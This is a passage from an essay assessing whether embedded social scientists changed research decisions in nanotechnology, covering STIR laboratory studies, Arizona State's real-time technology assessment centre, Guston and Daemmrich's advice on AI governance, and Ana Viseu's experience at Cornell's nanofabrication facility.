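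The 30 studies show that scientists in many countries and fields will talk to an embedded researcher about their decisions, and that adjustments often accompany these conversations. Individual cases are a better basis for judging how much the conversations contributed to the adjustments.

### What the scientists changed

Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, asked researchers in an American environmental engineering laboratory how they disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher called the discussion "a waste of time", because it slowed his research without any clear benefit, and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the same researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether to treat them as hazardous.

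This is a change in procedure, the third step, and it is more impressive than many of the others because the new precaution did not help the experiments. The researcher had objected to the conversation but acted on it anyway. The timing suggests that Miorin's questions led to the change, though Fisher and Guston describe it only briefly and do not say what the researcher did with the waste afterwards.

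Neither the researcher nor the group could determine at the meeting whether the materials belonged with hazardous waste. The researcher and Miorin then argued that such discussions are useful even when they change nothing immediately, because they expose gaps in policy that only people at the bench would notice. Miorin also had to rethink his understanding of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify inaction.

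Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients after she used the protocol with one researcher and led a group discussion on responsible innovation. The newsletter is also a change in procedure, and an outsider could check that it exists. But a newsletter mainly carries information from scientists to patients, and Fisher and Guston do not report that patients gained any say in the research.

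Other adjustments only made the work more efficient. In one laboratory that Fisher does not name, researchers shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. In another, they found a new approach to an experiment that had failed. Fisher concluded from such cases that scientific creativity and responsiveness to society can reinforce each other. They can, but making a process faster is not necessarily a response to a societal concern. If the 66% includes studies with only this kind of improvement, it is too high an estimate of how often societal concerns changed what scientists did.

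### Whether anyone stopped a project

Neither Fisher's final report nor the annual report he wrote with Guston mentions a group that stopped or delayed a project for societal reasons. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher who studied laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States, came closest to challenging a whole research agenda on societal grounds. She noticed that the vision behind her American laboratory's long-term research had changed over the years, so that two contradictory visions were now used to justify it.

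Lucivero presented this analysis to the whole group. The director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. Unlike most of the doctoral students in these studies, he had the authority to do so. But Fisher and Guston do not report that the group then reconsidered it, so the case counts only as a change in reflection. The director of Lucivero's second laboratory told her half-jokingly, "you make us think about things we are not supposed to think about."

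As designed, the programme was unlikely to stop any project. An investigator had about three months, usually worked with junior scientists and left every decision to them. Fisher was also trying to reassure laboratories. One of his students recalls him repeating that the programme should "give the lie" to the belief that social scientists slow research down. Cancelling a project, even wisely, would have supported that belief.

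### Research in commercial settings

The few studies of commercial research are especially relevant to AI companies. Robin Phelps spent April to August 2009 at a small Colorado nanomaterials company, identified by the pseudonym Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials. It had grown out of university research and employed four scientists with doctorates, an operations manager and two founding executives. Phelps met two of the scientists every week and attended the company's project reviews.

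Phelps and Fisher found four non-technical influences on research decisions in part of the resulting material: economics, intellectual property, relations with the university, and environment, health and safety. Economics far outweighed the rest. Intellectual property and university relations mattered mostly for economic reasons, since patents kept competitors out and the university was a research partner.

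Safety was the only one of the four that every participant mentioned. When a new opportunity required hydrazine, a hazardous chemical used in rocket fuel, someone asked how to handle it safely, and a participant agreed to find out from its largest producer. Another worried that the carbon in one application might overheat and set the material on fire. Either problem could injure people and ruin a product, so the company had its own reasons to care about both.

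Participants rarely raised broader questions on their own, such as who would hold power over the technology, who could choose whether to use it, and how its benefits would be distributed. Phelps and Fisher thought that the scientists simply did not consider these subjects when weighing their options, and were not avoiding them. Once Phelps brought them up through the protocol, conversations about single decisions gradually widened to include the industry, the market and society.

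Environmental benefits received attention partly because they attracted investment. "We can raise money with green," one researcher said, and another participant thought carbon credits could be a "cash cow". At a project meeting the same day, somebody asked, "How green is it when it uses nasty precursors?", meaning the chemicals that go into the product. A company has an obvious incentive to encourage talk of environmental benefits as a way to raise money, but it also needs people who will question whether the benefits are real. In this case somebody did so without the visitor's help.

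Phelps and Fisher's analysis is better evidence of what a small company discusses without intervention than of whether embedding changed the company's research. They did not design it to test for such a change, and they report none. An embedded researcher could widen the discussion there, but seven people whose livelihoods depended on finding customers had little freedom to act on the wider questions.

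Paul Ellwood, a management student, worked in a British nanotechnology laboratory that developed commercial applications, according to the STIR seminar page (2022). One researcher he followed was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to plates after washing. The researcher found no sticking in the wet part of the cycle, then switched to the dry part, where the results were much more revealing. Ellwood noted that the possibility of switching had come up during an earlier session with the protocol.

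Fisher and Guston call the switch a deliberate change of research direction, which would put it on the fourth step. The switch could matter to the public, since people eat from the plates. But Fisher and Guston do not say that the researcher switched for this reason, and the lack of results from the wet cycle was a sufficient reason by itself. As with the nanotube catalyst in Colorado, the conversation may have led to a good idea that happened to have a societal side.

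Ellwood thought the protocol had let the researcher consider a wider range of issues than those raised by his commercial "innovation partners". Researchers who depend on a partner's money tend to study the partner's questions. A visitor with no stake in the product can raise other questions, even if the researcher takes them up for technical reasons.

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) took the method into industrial biotechnology. Its subtitle refers to redefining what is "part of the job" of researchers in industry, which is partly up to management. Employees may become interested in the social effects of their work, but if their managers do not treat that interest as work, they have to fit it around deadlines. Companies can also keep social scientists out, and two attempts to arrange similar collaborations failed before other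 companies agreed.

### Decisions made on other floors

The commercial studies point to a more general objection, that much of what determines a technology's future happens outside the laboratory. Scientists also deal with funding agencies, policymakers, investors and corporate partners, whose decisions limit what can happen at the bench. An embedded researcher may wait a long time for an important decision in the laboratory and end up influencing only minor ones.

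Some critics go further and argue that embedding is too convenient for policymakers. In their view, it encourages the idea that the future of technology is the sum of small choices made by individual researchers. Responsible innovation then requires little more than prudent scientists and a public prepared for whatever they produce. Governments and companies can avoid asking whether a technology is worth developing, because they appear to have delegated responsibility to researchers, who cannot answer that question.

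The programme's cases support the milder version of this objection. Miorin's researchers could not decide how to classify their waste, because doing so required a policy as well as good intentions. Phelps and Fisher concluded that paying more attention to societal concerns would require changes both inside a laboratory and in the institutions around it. They noted that there were few clear regulations on nanomaterials to push the company towards caution.

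Fisher and Guston replied that the conflicts in public policy also appear in laboratory conversations. For example, a government may want innovation to be both fast and responsible, and a scientist has to reconcile those demands in a particular experiment. Fisher and Guston argued that researchers can work through such conflicts productively at the bench, and that what they learn there can inform policy. Nine laboratory scientists, including five directors, presented with the embedded researchers at a workshop in Washington.

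This is a good answer if the aim is to discover problems, but a weaker one if the aim is to solve them. The waste question might never have reached a policymaker if nobody had asked about it in the laboratory, but Fisher and Guston do not report that any disposal rule changed as a result.

Fisher also defended working in the laboratory on practical grounds. He told his students that attempts to control science from outside and from the top down had been "ineffective", though not necessarily misguided. Wynne's account of transgenic organisms suggests that this was too sweeping, because public controversy helped to change the direction of that research. Outside pressure can achieve things that an embedded researcher cannot, although it may also focus on the wrong issue. The two approaches are compatible, and embedded researchers may get a hearing more easily when a regulator or the public is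 already asking questions.

### A critique from inside the programme

One of Fisher's ten original students became a thorough critic of the method. Stavrianakis (2015), in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, described his months in a Swiss laboratory that engineered biological systems to produce valuable chemicals. Its members told him ethics was important in science, but they associated it with stem cells. Because they worked with bacteria and cell-free systems, they thought their research raised no ethical issues. One scientist said "I don't need any justification" when Stavrianakis asked whether his work needed any justification beyond curiosity and fun.

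Stavrianakis took out the protocol and his recorder more than a hundred times. In one session he spoke with Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher developing a way to manufacture an ingredient for a type of antibiotic. Doctors could not use these antibiotics because no cheap, efficient production method existed. The laboratory's director had said that such work easily motivated students because it concerned "saving lives" and not necessarily money.

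Giovanni knew that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, but he expected them to start when drug resistance became serious enough. When Stavrianakis asked about alternatives, Giovanni suggested making enough of the product for clinical trials and then looking for a pharmaceutical partner. He added that cosmetics companies might also be interested, since the drug worked against acne. Stavrianakis saw no sign that Giovanni felt any conflict between the two purposes. Stavrianakis typed up the completed form and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. A week or so later, Giovanni told him that a large pharmaceutical company had recruited him.

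The protocol brought out the considerations and alternatives, as intended. But Giovanni already understood them, and becoming more aware of them would not have made companies invest in antibiotics. The case illustrates the problem of other floors. It is also hard to reconcile with Fisher's statistics, in which every study that made frequent use of the protocol recorded an adjustment to practice. Stavrianakis surely used it frequently, yet his article describes no adjustment in Basel. He may have reported one to the programme but not thought it worth discussing in the article.

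His main argument concerns how the programme judged success. At a workshop in summer 2010, Schuurbiers presented his examples of second-order learning, in which researchers question their goals and values. One was the student who preferred a mouse gene to a human one. Fisher found it potentially interesting but asked, "So what? Did this stick with someone?" He said he would certainly care if it had consequences.

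Schuurbiers objected that second-order learning meant reflecting on the research system, and that Fisher was now also demanding consequences. Fisher denied this but said there had to be "something more". He added that the written version had convinced him, while the presentation had left him doubting that any of the examples showed second-order learning. In their annual report eighteen months later, Fisher and Guston described Schuurbiers's findings on second-order learning as significant and did not mention Fisher's reservations.

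Both men had a point. Fisher was right to ask for evidence beyond a thoughtful answer to a leading question. But if reflection counts only when it changes the research, investigators will look for practical improvements, and the easiest ones to obtain are those the scientists already want. Investigators are then likely to stop asking whether the research should be done at all.

Stavrianakis concluded that the method had turned the social scientist into an "actant", a term from the sociology of science, which he used to mean a mechanism that modifies what people do. The investigators reflected back what was already present in the laboratory and helped scientists observe themselves. They did not represent patients, the law or any other outside group. He contrasted this with the work of the sociologists Vololona Rabeharisoa and Michel Callon with the French Muscular Dystrophy Association. There,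 the disease gave patients, doctors and researchers a common problem, and the sociologists helped them redefine their roles.

Fisher had worried about this too. Stavrianakis quotes him wondering whether the "tragedy" of the programme was "that we're simply doing the modern project better", that is, helping science go on as before, only more efficiently.

Stavrianakis sets a demanding standard in his critique: a worthwhile collaboration lets the participants identify a problem or do something that neither side could have managed alone. Keeping nanomaterials out of the municipal waste is worthwhile even if the anthropologist learns nothing from it. But Stavrianakis also identifies how embedded researchers can be captured without salaries or threats. If they must prove that they are useful to the host, they may gradually stop asking questions that the host finds useless, and they may sincerely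 regard this as good collaboration.

In *From Affect to Action*, Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein (2021) later acknowledged that scientists tend to treat embedded researchers as either "adversarial outsiders or co-opted insiders". They examined three STIR studies for moments of "disconcertment", when an encounter left somebody uneasy, and argued that paying attention to this unease can make collaboration more productive. An investigator who notices discomfort might explore its cause instead of smoothing it over or turning it into an accusation.

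That is sensible advice for someone in danger of becoming too agreeable, but it depends on a host who is willing to explore the disagreement. If the host listens politely and carries on as before, the advice gives the investigator no further recourse. The method has continued to spread, and the organisers of the 2022 seminars counted more than 80 STIR studies worldwide.

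## Arizona: real-time technology assessment of nanotechnology

The STIR studies grew out of a larger project, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), which was independent of any host laboratory. Besides sending researchers into laboratories, the centre tracked nanotechnology research worldwide, surveyed opinion and organised public discussions. Critics of embedding argue that people outside the laboratory make many of the decisions that matter. If they are right, a centre like this had a better chance of reaching those people.

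Its method was real-time technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects and public reception while scientists are still developing it, and reporting the results to them.

### The 2002 proposal

From 1974 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the consequences of new technologies. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argued that offices of this kind mostly told society how to respond to technologies that already existed, and had little contact with researchers. They preferred an idea from a 1947 government report by the economist John Steelman, who wanted social scientists to work "hand in hand with the natural scientists" and deal with problems as they arose.

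Guston and Sarewitz thought nobody could predict what nanotechnology would do. They compared the problem to hurricanes. Nobody can forecast hurricanes far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still limit the damage. Similarly, researchers could make small decisions, watch the results and adjust, provided somebody kept track of the research and of what people wanted from it.

The proposal had four components. Historical case studies would show how society had responded to similar technologies, and a map of current research would show who was working on what. Surveys and media analysis would give early warning of public concerns. Finally, researchers and members of the public would discuss possible futures together, and the assessors would record whether these discussions affected the research.

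One example was a tiny crystal called a zeolite, with pores designed to trap a particular pollutant. Such crystals might float through dirty air and clean it, but people who wanted cleaner air might still object to breathing them in. Surveys could reveal this objection before anyone had invested much in the idea. Scientists and members of the public would then discuss a scenario for the crystals' use and develop alternative scenarios. The scientists would take these back to their colleagues and perhaps choose a different research question or application. In interviews or diaries, participants would describe what they did, and the assessors would check whether the research had moved towards one of the alternative scenarios.

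Guston and Sarewitz hypothesized that public deliberation would lead researchers to change their priorities and directions, and they presented this hypothesis as testable. Such a change is the fourth step on the five-step scale, higher than most of the laboratory studies reached. But scientists change their plans for many reasons, so a convincing test would also need comparable laboratories that held no such discussions, which the proposal did not include. The proposal also recommended starting with pilot projects that were likely to succeed, which was a reasonable way to win support but would reveal little about how often the method works.

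They also expected practical difficulties. Nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment, and the public might not care about products that did not yet exist. They suggested paying participants if necessary and funding the work with a small share of the research budget, as the genome project had done for ELSI.

### Four activities

In 2005 the National Science Foundation awarded Arizona State $6.2 million over five years for the centre and gave a sister centre at Santa Barbara $5 million (Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*). A renewal added $6.5 million for five more years (ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*). The main partners were the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

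In its award abstract (reproduced on Grantome), the centre proposed to test whether innovation could be "steered toward socially desirable goals" if research institutions became better at social learning. It called its larger aim anticipatory governance, meaning a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. This capacity combines foresight about plausible futures, engagement with the public, and integration of social science with technical research.

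The centre's four activities differed slightly from those in the 2002 proposal. It dropped historical case studies as a separate component and added the measurement of effects on researchers. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2010 to September 14, 2011* (2011) describes all four activities after more than five years of work.

To map nanotechnology research, a team led from Georgia Tech compiled 1.6 million publication and 116,000 patent records. It found that research on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety effects was growing quickly but was orders of magnitude smaller than the whole field. A related project compared the promises made for nanotechnology with what researchers were doing, and concluded that nanotechnology-based cancer therapies would probably do little to reduce health inequalities. Funders could have used both findings to reconsider their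 priorities.

The centre ran the 2007 surveys that compared the public's worries with those of scientists. Compared with a 2004 survey, they showed that knowledge of nanotechnology had risen among college graduates and fallen among people who had not finished high school. Leading nanoscientists who perceived greater risks were more supportive of regulation, but the benefits they perceived made no significant difference. The nanoscientists surveyed saw the greatest need for new rules in surveillance and privacy, human enhancement, medicine and the environment.

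In 2008 the centre held a National Citizens' Technology Forum on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Six groups of 9 to 15 people around the country deliberated for a month and tried to agree on policy recommendations. A year later, the political scientist Michael Cobb compared the participants with people who had applied but not taken part. Participants still knew more about human enhancement and believed they were more active in civic life. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most evaluations of embedding provide, but it concerns the effect on citizens and does not show whether any scientist used the recommendations.

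The centre also sponsored teams of design, business and engineering students, who invented products with a social purpose. One team designed a playground that would generate electricity from children's movements. Societal aims did guide the students' designs, but that was the purpose of their course assignment, and they had no existing research programme to change.

**Measuring effects on researchers.** From spring 2006 the centre interviewed its scientific collaborators every year about their knowledge, professional identity and practices. This was the most direct test of its hypothesis, and it seems to have been the weakest of the four activities. When the centre extended the interviews to more departments, response rates fell, possibly because scientists were tired of being interviewed. It interviewed only 14 people in the sixth year. All of them were collaborators, so the centre could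 not tell how much their views would have changed without its work.

The STIR studies were part of this fourth activity and provided much richer evidence about individual decisions. Another project looked for similar work at the National Science Foundation's nanotechnology centres. The centres' websites listed a wide range of activities, but few integrated social and technical research.

### The study of nanotechnology and the brain

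The centre wanted to show that its methods could work together, so it attempted an assessment it called "end-to-end". The subject was nanotechnology and the brain, including possible improvements to memory, attention or other mental abilities. This was part of the larger theme of human identity, enhancement and biology, which had been in the centre's plans since the first award.

The centre's citizens' forum discussed human enhancement, and its survey of scientists identified it as an area needing regulation. In 2007–08 the student design teams worked on products for human health and enhancement. CNS-ASU reported that the assessment had systematically connected the theme with its mapping, polling, deliberation and other methods, but its summary does not specify what each contributed to the conclusions.

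The main product was a book, *Nanotechnology, the Brain and the Future*, the third volume in a series edited by Guston. Its four editors all came from the centre and included Jason Robert, of the university's School of Life Sciences; Clark Miller, a political scientist; and Hays, who had been a doctoral student there. The volume drew on research by undergraduates.

The centre reported finding that nanotechnology had a "significant and substantive connection" with issues in cognitive and other kinds of enhancement. This is a modest result for such a large effort, since the centre chose the theme because it expected a connection. The book may well contain more specific findings, but the centre selected this one for its funder.

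The centre itself was the clearest user of the brain study. Matt Harsh, a postdoctoral fellow, studied how the assessment had worked and passed on the lessons to colleagues studying nanotechnology and equality. The centre then planned its next theme, nanotechnology in cities, with the different methods connected from the start. Its summary of the brain study names no laboratory, company or agency that used the results. On the five-step scale, the study therefore offers no evidence that anyone's nanotechnology research changed.

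The combined assessment was also slow. The centre submitted the finished manuscript, which it described as "long-awaited", in the centre's sixth year. The forum and surveys had produced results earlier, but a laboratory could have finished several projects and trained a complete cohort of doctoral students while waiting for the combined assessment. Real-time assessment has to keep pace with the research to be useful, and keeping pace would be even harder with a technology that develops faster than nanotechnology did.

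### What the evaluations measured

The centre's annual report mostly counts outputs. By early 2011 its researchers had written 110 peer-reviewed articles, including some still under review, and had given nearly 500 talks. Google Scholar listed 983 citations of the centre's work. Reviewers from the National Science Foundation asked why the list of publications was so short compared with the list of participants. The centre replied that, like "a good hegemon", it also provided networks and infrastructure for other scholars.

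These figures measure publications and contacts. The annual report also makes a claim about the scientists' work, stating that interaction with them had led to "identifiable changes in knowledge, identity, and practice". The evidence for changes in practice comes mainly from the STIR studies and has the same weaknesses, such as investigators reporting their own results.

Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) reviewed the centre in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, published in *Science and Public Policy*. They considered whether this kind of social science makes scientists and research communities more reflective and more responsive to society. Three of the five authors had led the work under review: Guston as director, Elizabeth Corley in the opinion research, and Fisher in the work on researchers. They knew the centre better than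 an outsider could, but had an interest in a favourable verdict. The paper set out to assess a capacity for reflection and responsiveness, which scientists may acquire without choosing different research.

*Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2013 survey of the centre's participants, which Radatz, Reinsborough and Fisher reported in an earlier working paper. It went to 798 people who had attended at least one meeting or event, and 440 replied. (The article gives the response rate as 51.3%, but 440 of 798 is 55%.) The centre's concepts had influenced respondents more than its skills or methods had, and many said they used the concepts in research. This could mean choosing a different experiment or only adding a paragraph to a paper. The researchers also interviewed 80 people, all active in the centre for more than a year, who had therefore probably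 found it worthwhile.

Youtie and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the centre had helped create a network of scholars. They collected 1,760 publications on nanotechnology and society from 1990 to early 2013. Among the 467 authors with at least two papers, the centre's senior members averaged 7.3 co-authorship links, compared with 2.0 for authors with no connection to the centre. Physical and biological science articles accounted for 35% of the citations of the centre's work, so it reached scientists as well as other social scientists.

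The evidence on how often people cited the centre's papers is less clear. The article puts the centre's share of the papers at just over 10% and its share of the citations at 14%, which would mean that its papers received more citations than average. But the article also counts 292 papers associated with the centre. If all of these are among the 1,760 papers, the centre's share was 17%, and its papers received fewer citations than average. The citation count also includes authors citing themselves.

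Most of the article's authors worked in the centre's research programmes, and the centre's grant paid for the study. They acknowledge that the centre's reach might simply reflect its size and resources. They argue persuasively that it was at the middle of a network of scholars, but a chemist can be in a network with social scientists without doing anything differently.

The article contains one possible case of a changed research choice. Some environmental scientists who studied the spread of nanoparticles decided to name consumer products that children were likely to eat. Youtie and colleagues first describe this as a choice about how to frame a publication and later as a choice of research topic. Only a new topic would clearly reach the fourth step of the scale. One of the scientists was unsure where the idea had come from: "I don't know if it's CNS". The publication cited none of the centre's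 work, so a citation count would have missed any influence the centre had.

The centre's support for science and engineering students is a better example. It paid a third of some doctoral students' tuition and stipends in exchange for part of their time. Guston and Daemmrich (2024) report in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act* that these students brought societal perspectives into their dissertations and opened up new areas of research. One was anticipatory life cycle assessment, which estimates a technology's environmental effects before it is in wide use. This is a change of research direction, although the account comes from the centre's former director. The students could take up these questions because the centre paid for part of their time, which a visiting observer usually cannot do.

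### Budgets and priorities

Some of the centre's results reached federal officials. Jan Youtie, who helped lead the mapping work, briefed a working group that included the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration on findings about how nanotechnology researchers used safety knowledge. Guston and the leaders of the opinion research took part in strategic planning for the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

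CNS-ASU also pointed to official documents that had taken up its ideas. The initiative's 2007 strategic plan endorsed scenarios as a way to think about the future, and a National Science Foundation budget summary for 2012 highlighted research that integrates social and natural science. A 2010 report on the future of nanotechnology treated anticipatory governance as important, but Guston and two colleagues had taken part in the study behind it.

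In all three documents, officials or advisers endorsed the centre's methods. These endorsements may have helped social scientists obtain funding, but they do not show that anyone changed which nanotechnologies the government supported. The centre had findings relevant to that choice, such as the small scale of safety research and the poor prospects for reducing health inequalities, but it did not link them to any budget decision in its account of its influence on policy. Budget problems had also hampered its work with Congress by distracting potential partners such as the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus.

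The centre had more success at its own university. Arizona State changed how it trains scientists by making societal training a requirement of its new doctoral programme in biological design. Outside museums also used the centre's work. NISE Net's *Nano and Society* (2014) describes how the centre's social scientists and museum staff developed workshops and educational materials together. One museum educator said that comparing scientists' opinions with the public's had led to several new programmes. The museums could use that finding immediately because explaining science to the public was already their job, whereas an agency that wanted to act on the centre's findings about health inequalities might have had to take money from a project it already supported.

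### After the funding ended

The foundation's support ended in 2016. A winter school the centre had founded continued with other funding and was expected to have trained more than 170 early-career researchers by January 2025. Guston also helped establish the School for the Future of Innovation in Society at Arizona State, which gave this kind of scholarship a permanent place in the university.

The ideas spread beyond nanotechnology. Guston and Daemmrich note that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy countries, endorsed anticipatory governance in 2024, and that the responsible innovation framework used by Britain's main funder of engineering research derives largely from anticipatory governance. This suggests a lasting influence on policy language and perhaps on procedure. Whether research changed as a result depends on what funders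 and scientists do with the frameworks.

Less seems to have survived within nanotechnology. Berube (2018) wrote that large grants included social scientists "sometimes as window dressing", and that a social scientist on a research team probably had no colleague there from the same field. Even after a decade of support for two specialist centres, the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office felt a need to rebuild its links with social scientists, and held a workshop in July 2024 partly for that purpose. The organisers invited ten social scientists, deliberately including few who specialised in nanotechnology, to attract new people and approaches.

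### Guston's advice on AI and other technologies

In August 2024 the National Science Foundation asked for advice on how to handle the ethical, social, safety and security aspects of the research it funds. Guston replied with Arthur Daemmrich, who directs the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. They wrote that AI "requires the most attention" because it was affecting so many areas at once, from markets and energy to mental health. But they did not want AI to displace work on synthetic biology, geoengineering and other technologies.

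They also warned against relying on the usual definition of risk, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This calculation does not show who benefits and who suffers, and it is of little use for a new technology when there are no data to put into it. They recommended asking throughout a project who would gain and who would lose from doing the research in a particular way.

Their main institutional proposal was to create one or two independent centres for each important technology, with funding for science students as in Arizona. Such a centre could study AI without depending on an AI company for salaries, though gaining access would be harder. The foundation can make cooperation a condition of a university's grant, but the leading AI companies do not depend on its grants and could refuse to admit the centre's researchers.

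Guston and Daemmrich advised that social scientists who work inside technical projects start as early as possible. They had seen good collaborations develop from early partnerships, but had also seen social scientists become frustrated because there were too few of them and because their position depended too much on the technical work for them to influence its direction. Adding even highly respected social scientists to an existing project was, in their words, "not a recipe for success".

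Yet Guston and Daemmrich also suggested that the foundation could quickly place embedded researchers in projects it was already funding, by offering those projects extra money. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, since a researcher added this way also joins work that other people have planned. They did require that the project name a social scientist or humanities scholar as one of its principal investigators, the people formally in charge of a grant. This would give the newcomer a more senior position than the doctoral students in the STIR studies usually had, though still not control of the project.

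## Cornell: the in-house social scientist of a nanofabrication facility

Ana Viseu worked at Cornell University from 2004 to 2007 without the separate grant or director that the Arizona centre had. She was on the payroll of the Cornell NanoScale Facility, which she had come to study, so her position was closer to a salaried job at an AI company than the visiting studies were.

The facility exists mainly to let outside users make nanoscale structures and devices, not to do its own research. Its clean room, a workspace kept almost free of dust, holds equipment worth more than $100 million. Viseu, who was the facility's only social scientist, puts its full-time staff at about 30 and its operating budget at over $5 million.

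Her post came out of a funding competition. In 2003 the National Science Foundation invited bids to run a national network of such facilities. It told applicants to list the social and ethical issues that would concern them most, and to describe how scientists would cooperate with social scientists and ethicists. Cornell led the winning network of 12 sites and one affiliate. Its proposal promised to embed social scientists across the network.

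At Viseu's job interview, Bruce Lewenstein and Steve Hilgartner, of Cornell's department of science and technology studies, talked with her about ethnography, the close observation of a group from within. The facility's director then asked her whether it was too early to study the social and ethical implications of nanotechnology, and what those implications were. She replied that nobody could name them without more research. She left with the impression that hiring someone like her had not been his idea.

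His questions seem less dismissive in light of the funder's instructions. The foundation wanted a list of issues, and Viseu, as a candidate, would not supply one. They never settled this disagreement, which she thought contributed to her reputation as an underachiever.

At her first staff meeting, she was introduced as the facility's "ethics coordinator". She told the roughly 25 people there that she was a social scientist, not an ethicist. She wanted to study how the facility worked and develop new ways of collaborating, not to pass moral judgement on nanotechnology or assess individuals. Nobody asked a question. A director later told her that there was "only one of you and not 5 of you" because 95% of the budget went on infrastructure and running it.

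### A clean-room visit becomes outreach

Viseu's colleagues were polite but distant, so she took the safety course and asked one of them to teach her nanofabrication. The two spent three nights in the clean room, making carbon nanotube "trees" and nanocantilevers, tiny beams fixed at one end. People became friendlier the next day and complimented her on how careful she had been. Shannon Conley had earned trust the same way, by learning to copy DNA for her STIR studies.

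That evening the colleague told her that the director was excited about the visit and would include it in the facility's yearly review report as an outreach activity. Outreach normally means explaining science to the public, so the director would be reporting a social scientist's preparation for her own research as public education by the facility.

The facility captured her by giving her a harmless role, which let it show its funder some contact with society without changing anything it did. Nanotechnology practitioners she later interviewed also described her work as outreach. In a separate study, she and a colleague found that practitioners mostly met their social and ethical obligations through outreach, education and personal choices about what to study.

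### The student readings

The network ran a summer research programme for 81 undergraduates across the country, and Viseu and Lewenstein supervised one of its projects, a video on the social and ethical issues of nanofabrication. When Viseu overheard a student assume that someone in the humanities would know nothing about the work, she and Lewenstein emailed two readings to all 81 students. In the first, Lewenstein argued that research should reveal what the social issues are, instead of starting from a fixed list. The second described a fictional internship in which laboratory work turned out to involve politics and diplomacy.

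The next day, the director came to Viseu's cubicle for the first time. He said he did not like the texts and that the students would not like them either. He compared them to old mathematics classes that taught the language of mathematics instead of teaching that two plus two equals four. He also hoped for "good survey results", although nobody had planned a survey. She said she was sorry he felt that way, and he walked off.

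She accepts that he may have preferred practical examples to theory, and she does not report that he withdrew the readings or penalised her. But he ran the organisation that paid her, and she took his complaint as a display of power she "could not afford to ignore". Even if he meant only to give an opinion about teaching, his complaint could discourage her from trying something similar again.

Viseu did answer him, in an introduction she drafted for the network's website. It stated that nobody could list nanotechnology's social and ethical issues in advance, and it stayed online for years after she left. The introduction counts as changed talk, the first step on the five-step scale, although the words were hers and not the scientists'.

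### The "accommodating" users

Users sometimes broke the clean room's safety rules. The staff discussed these violations every week and decided to make training videos for some of the machines. At a meeting to plan the videos, Viseu suggested asking the users which machines they found difficult, since the videos were for them.

She remembers silence and looks of disbelief. One colleague said there were "so many problems with that", and the others agreed. The facility's manager then tentatively offered to talk to users who were "accommodating". This would have let the staff report that they had consulted users, but it would have defeated much of the purpose, because the people having trouble with the equipment were the most likely to cause an accident.

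This episode is the most revealing because the proposal was so modest. Viseu was suggesting a change of procedure that might have made the videos better and the clean room safer, not questioning nanotechnology or anybody's research. The staff may have had reasons she did not know, such as earlier trouble with particular users. She does not report whether they eventually consulted anyone. She describes a similar reaction months later, when she proposed that they try to hire a woman as a student assistant because few women worked there and they had an excellent female candidate.

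A second social scientist might not have changed the decision, but could have made the suggestion harder to dismiss as one person's odd idea. Viseu found that asserting her expertise on her own divided her from the people who paid her. Silence became her "most attractive option", though she was ashamed of it.

### Taking notes

In summer 2005 Viseu spoke at the facility's annual short course, which both staff and users attended. She wanted to show that culture existed in the laboratory. She described her observations of how people disagreed about what counted as contamination, negotiated their professional identities and treated particular tools as theirs. She chose general subjects to avoid identifying anyone. The talk seemed to go well.

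At the next staff meeting, the director announced that she was taking notes. He said he "guessed this was a public meeting" and that people should be careful what they said in front of her. He did not tell her to stop, which she concedes could count as implicit permission. The remark could still have damaged her research, because an ethnographer learns little from people who are guarding their words. She had been welcome to learn how the facility made things, but people became suspicious when she studied the facility itself.

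Just before Viseu left for a job at a Canadian university in 2007, the facility refused to give her a copy of the network's original funding proposal, as did an official at the National Science Foundation. Viseu suspects her employers saw her as a potential whistleblower, but says she cannot be certain. Organisations often keep funding proposals confidential. She evidently saw the text at some point, since her article quotes it.

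She regarded her attempt to create a new kind of collaboration as largely a failure, but the management had asked her to stay for another six months.

### The database

Viseu's employer was fairly clear about what it wanted. The network was building a web portal on nanotechnology's social and ethical issues, and it told her that the portal must include a comprehensive, up-to-date database of references. She objected that other groups already specialised in this and that Cornell would only produce an inferior copy, but she soon learned that the database was not negotiable.

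The yearly reports to the National Science Foundation always presented the portal as the main part of Viseu's work. A database suits such reports because anyone can count its entries, and a larger one suggests a stronger commitment to responsible development. Ethnography suits them less because it takes years and may end without a recommendation. Viseu wrote that she came to "impersonate the database", since its size and condition were treated as measures of her performance.

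The facility had to show results every year to keep its grant, and it passed that demand on to her. How those results were measured determined how she spent her time. An employee who has to maintain a bibliography has less time to find out why users keep breaking the safety rules, and a growing bibliography protects the facility from accusations that it neglects social issues. The technical staff could ignore the database without affecting her results.

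### "Designed to fail"

Viseu concluded that the institutional hiring of social scientists in technical facilities was "designed to fail". She was judging it against the goal of opening science to other people, questions and methods. In her view, the policy required social scientists to look after nanotechnology without disturbing it, so any contribution that disturbed it seemed hostile or ungrateful. The technical staff far outnumbered the social scientists and had nearly all the money and authority. The yearly reports rewarded consensus and countable products.

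Viseu wrote that she was a success story by the funder's standards. The facility had hired a social scientist, trained her, sent her to events and built her portal, so capture at Cornell was hard to see from outside. She never adopted her employer's outlook, and her article shows that she kept her critical judgement, but the job had made that judgement irrelevant to the facility's decisions.

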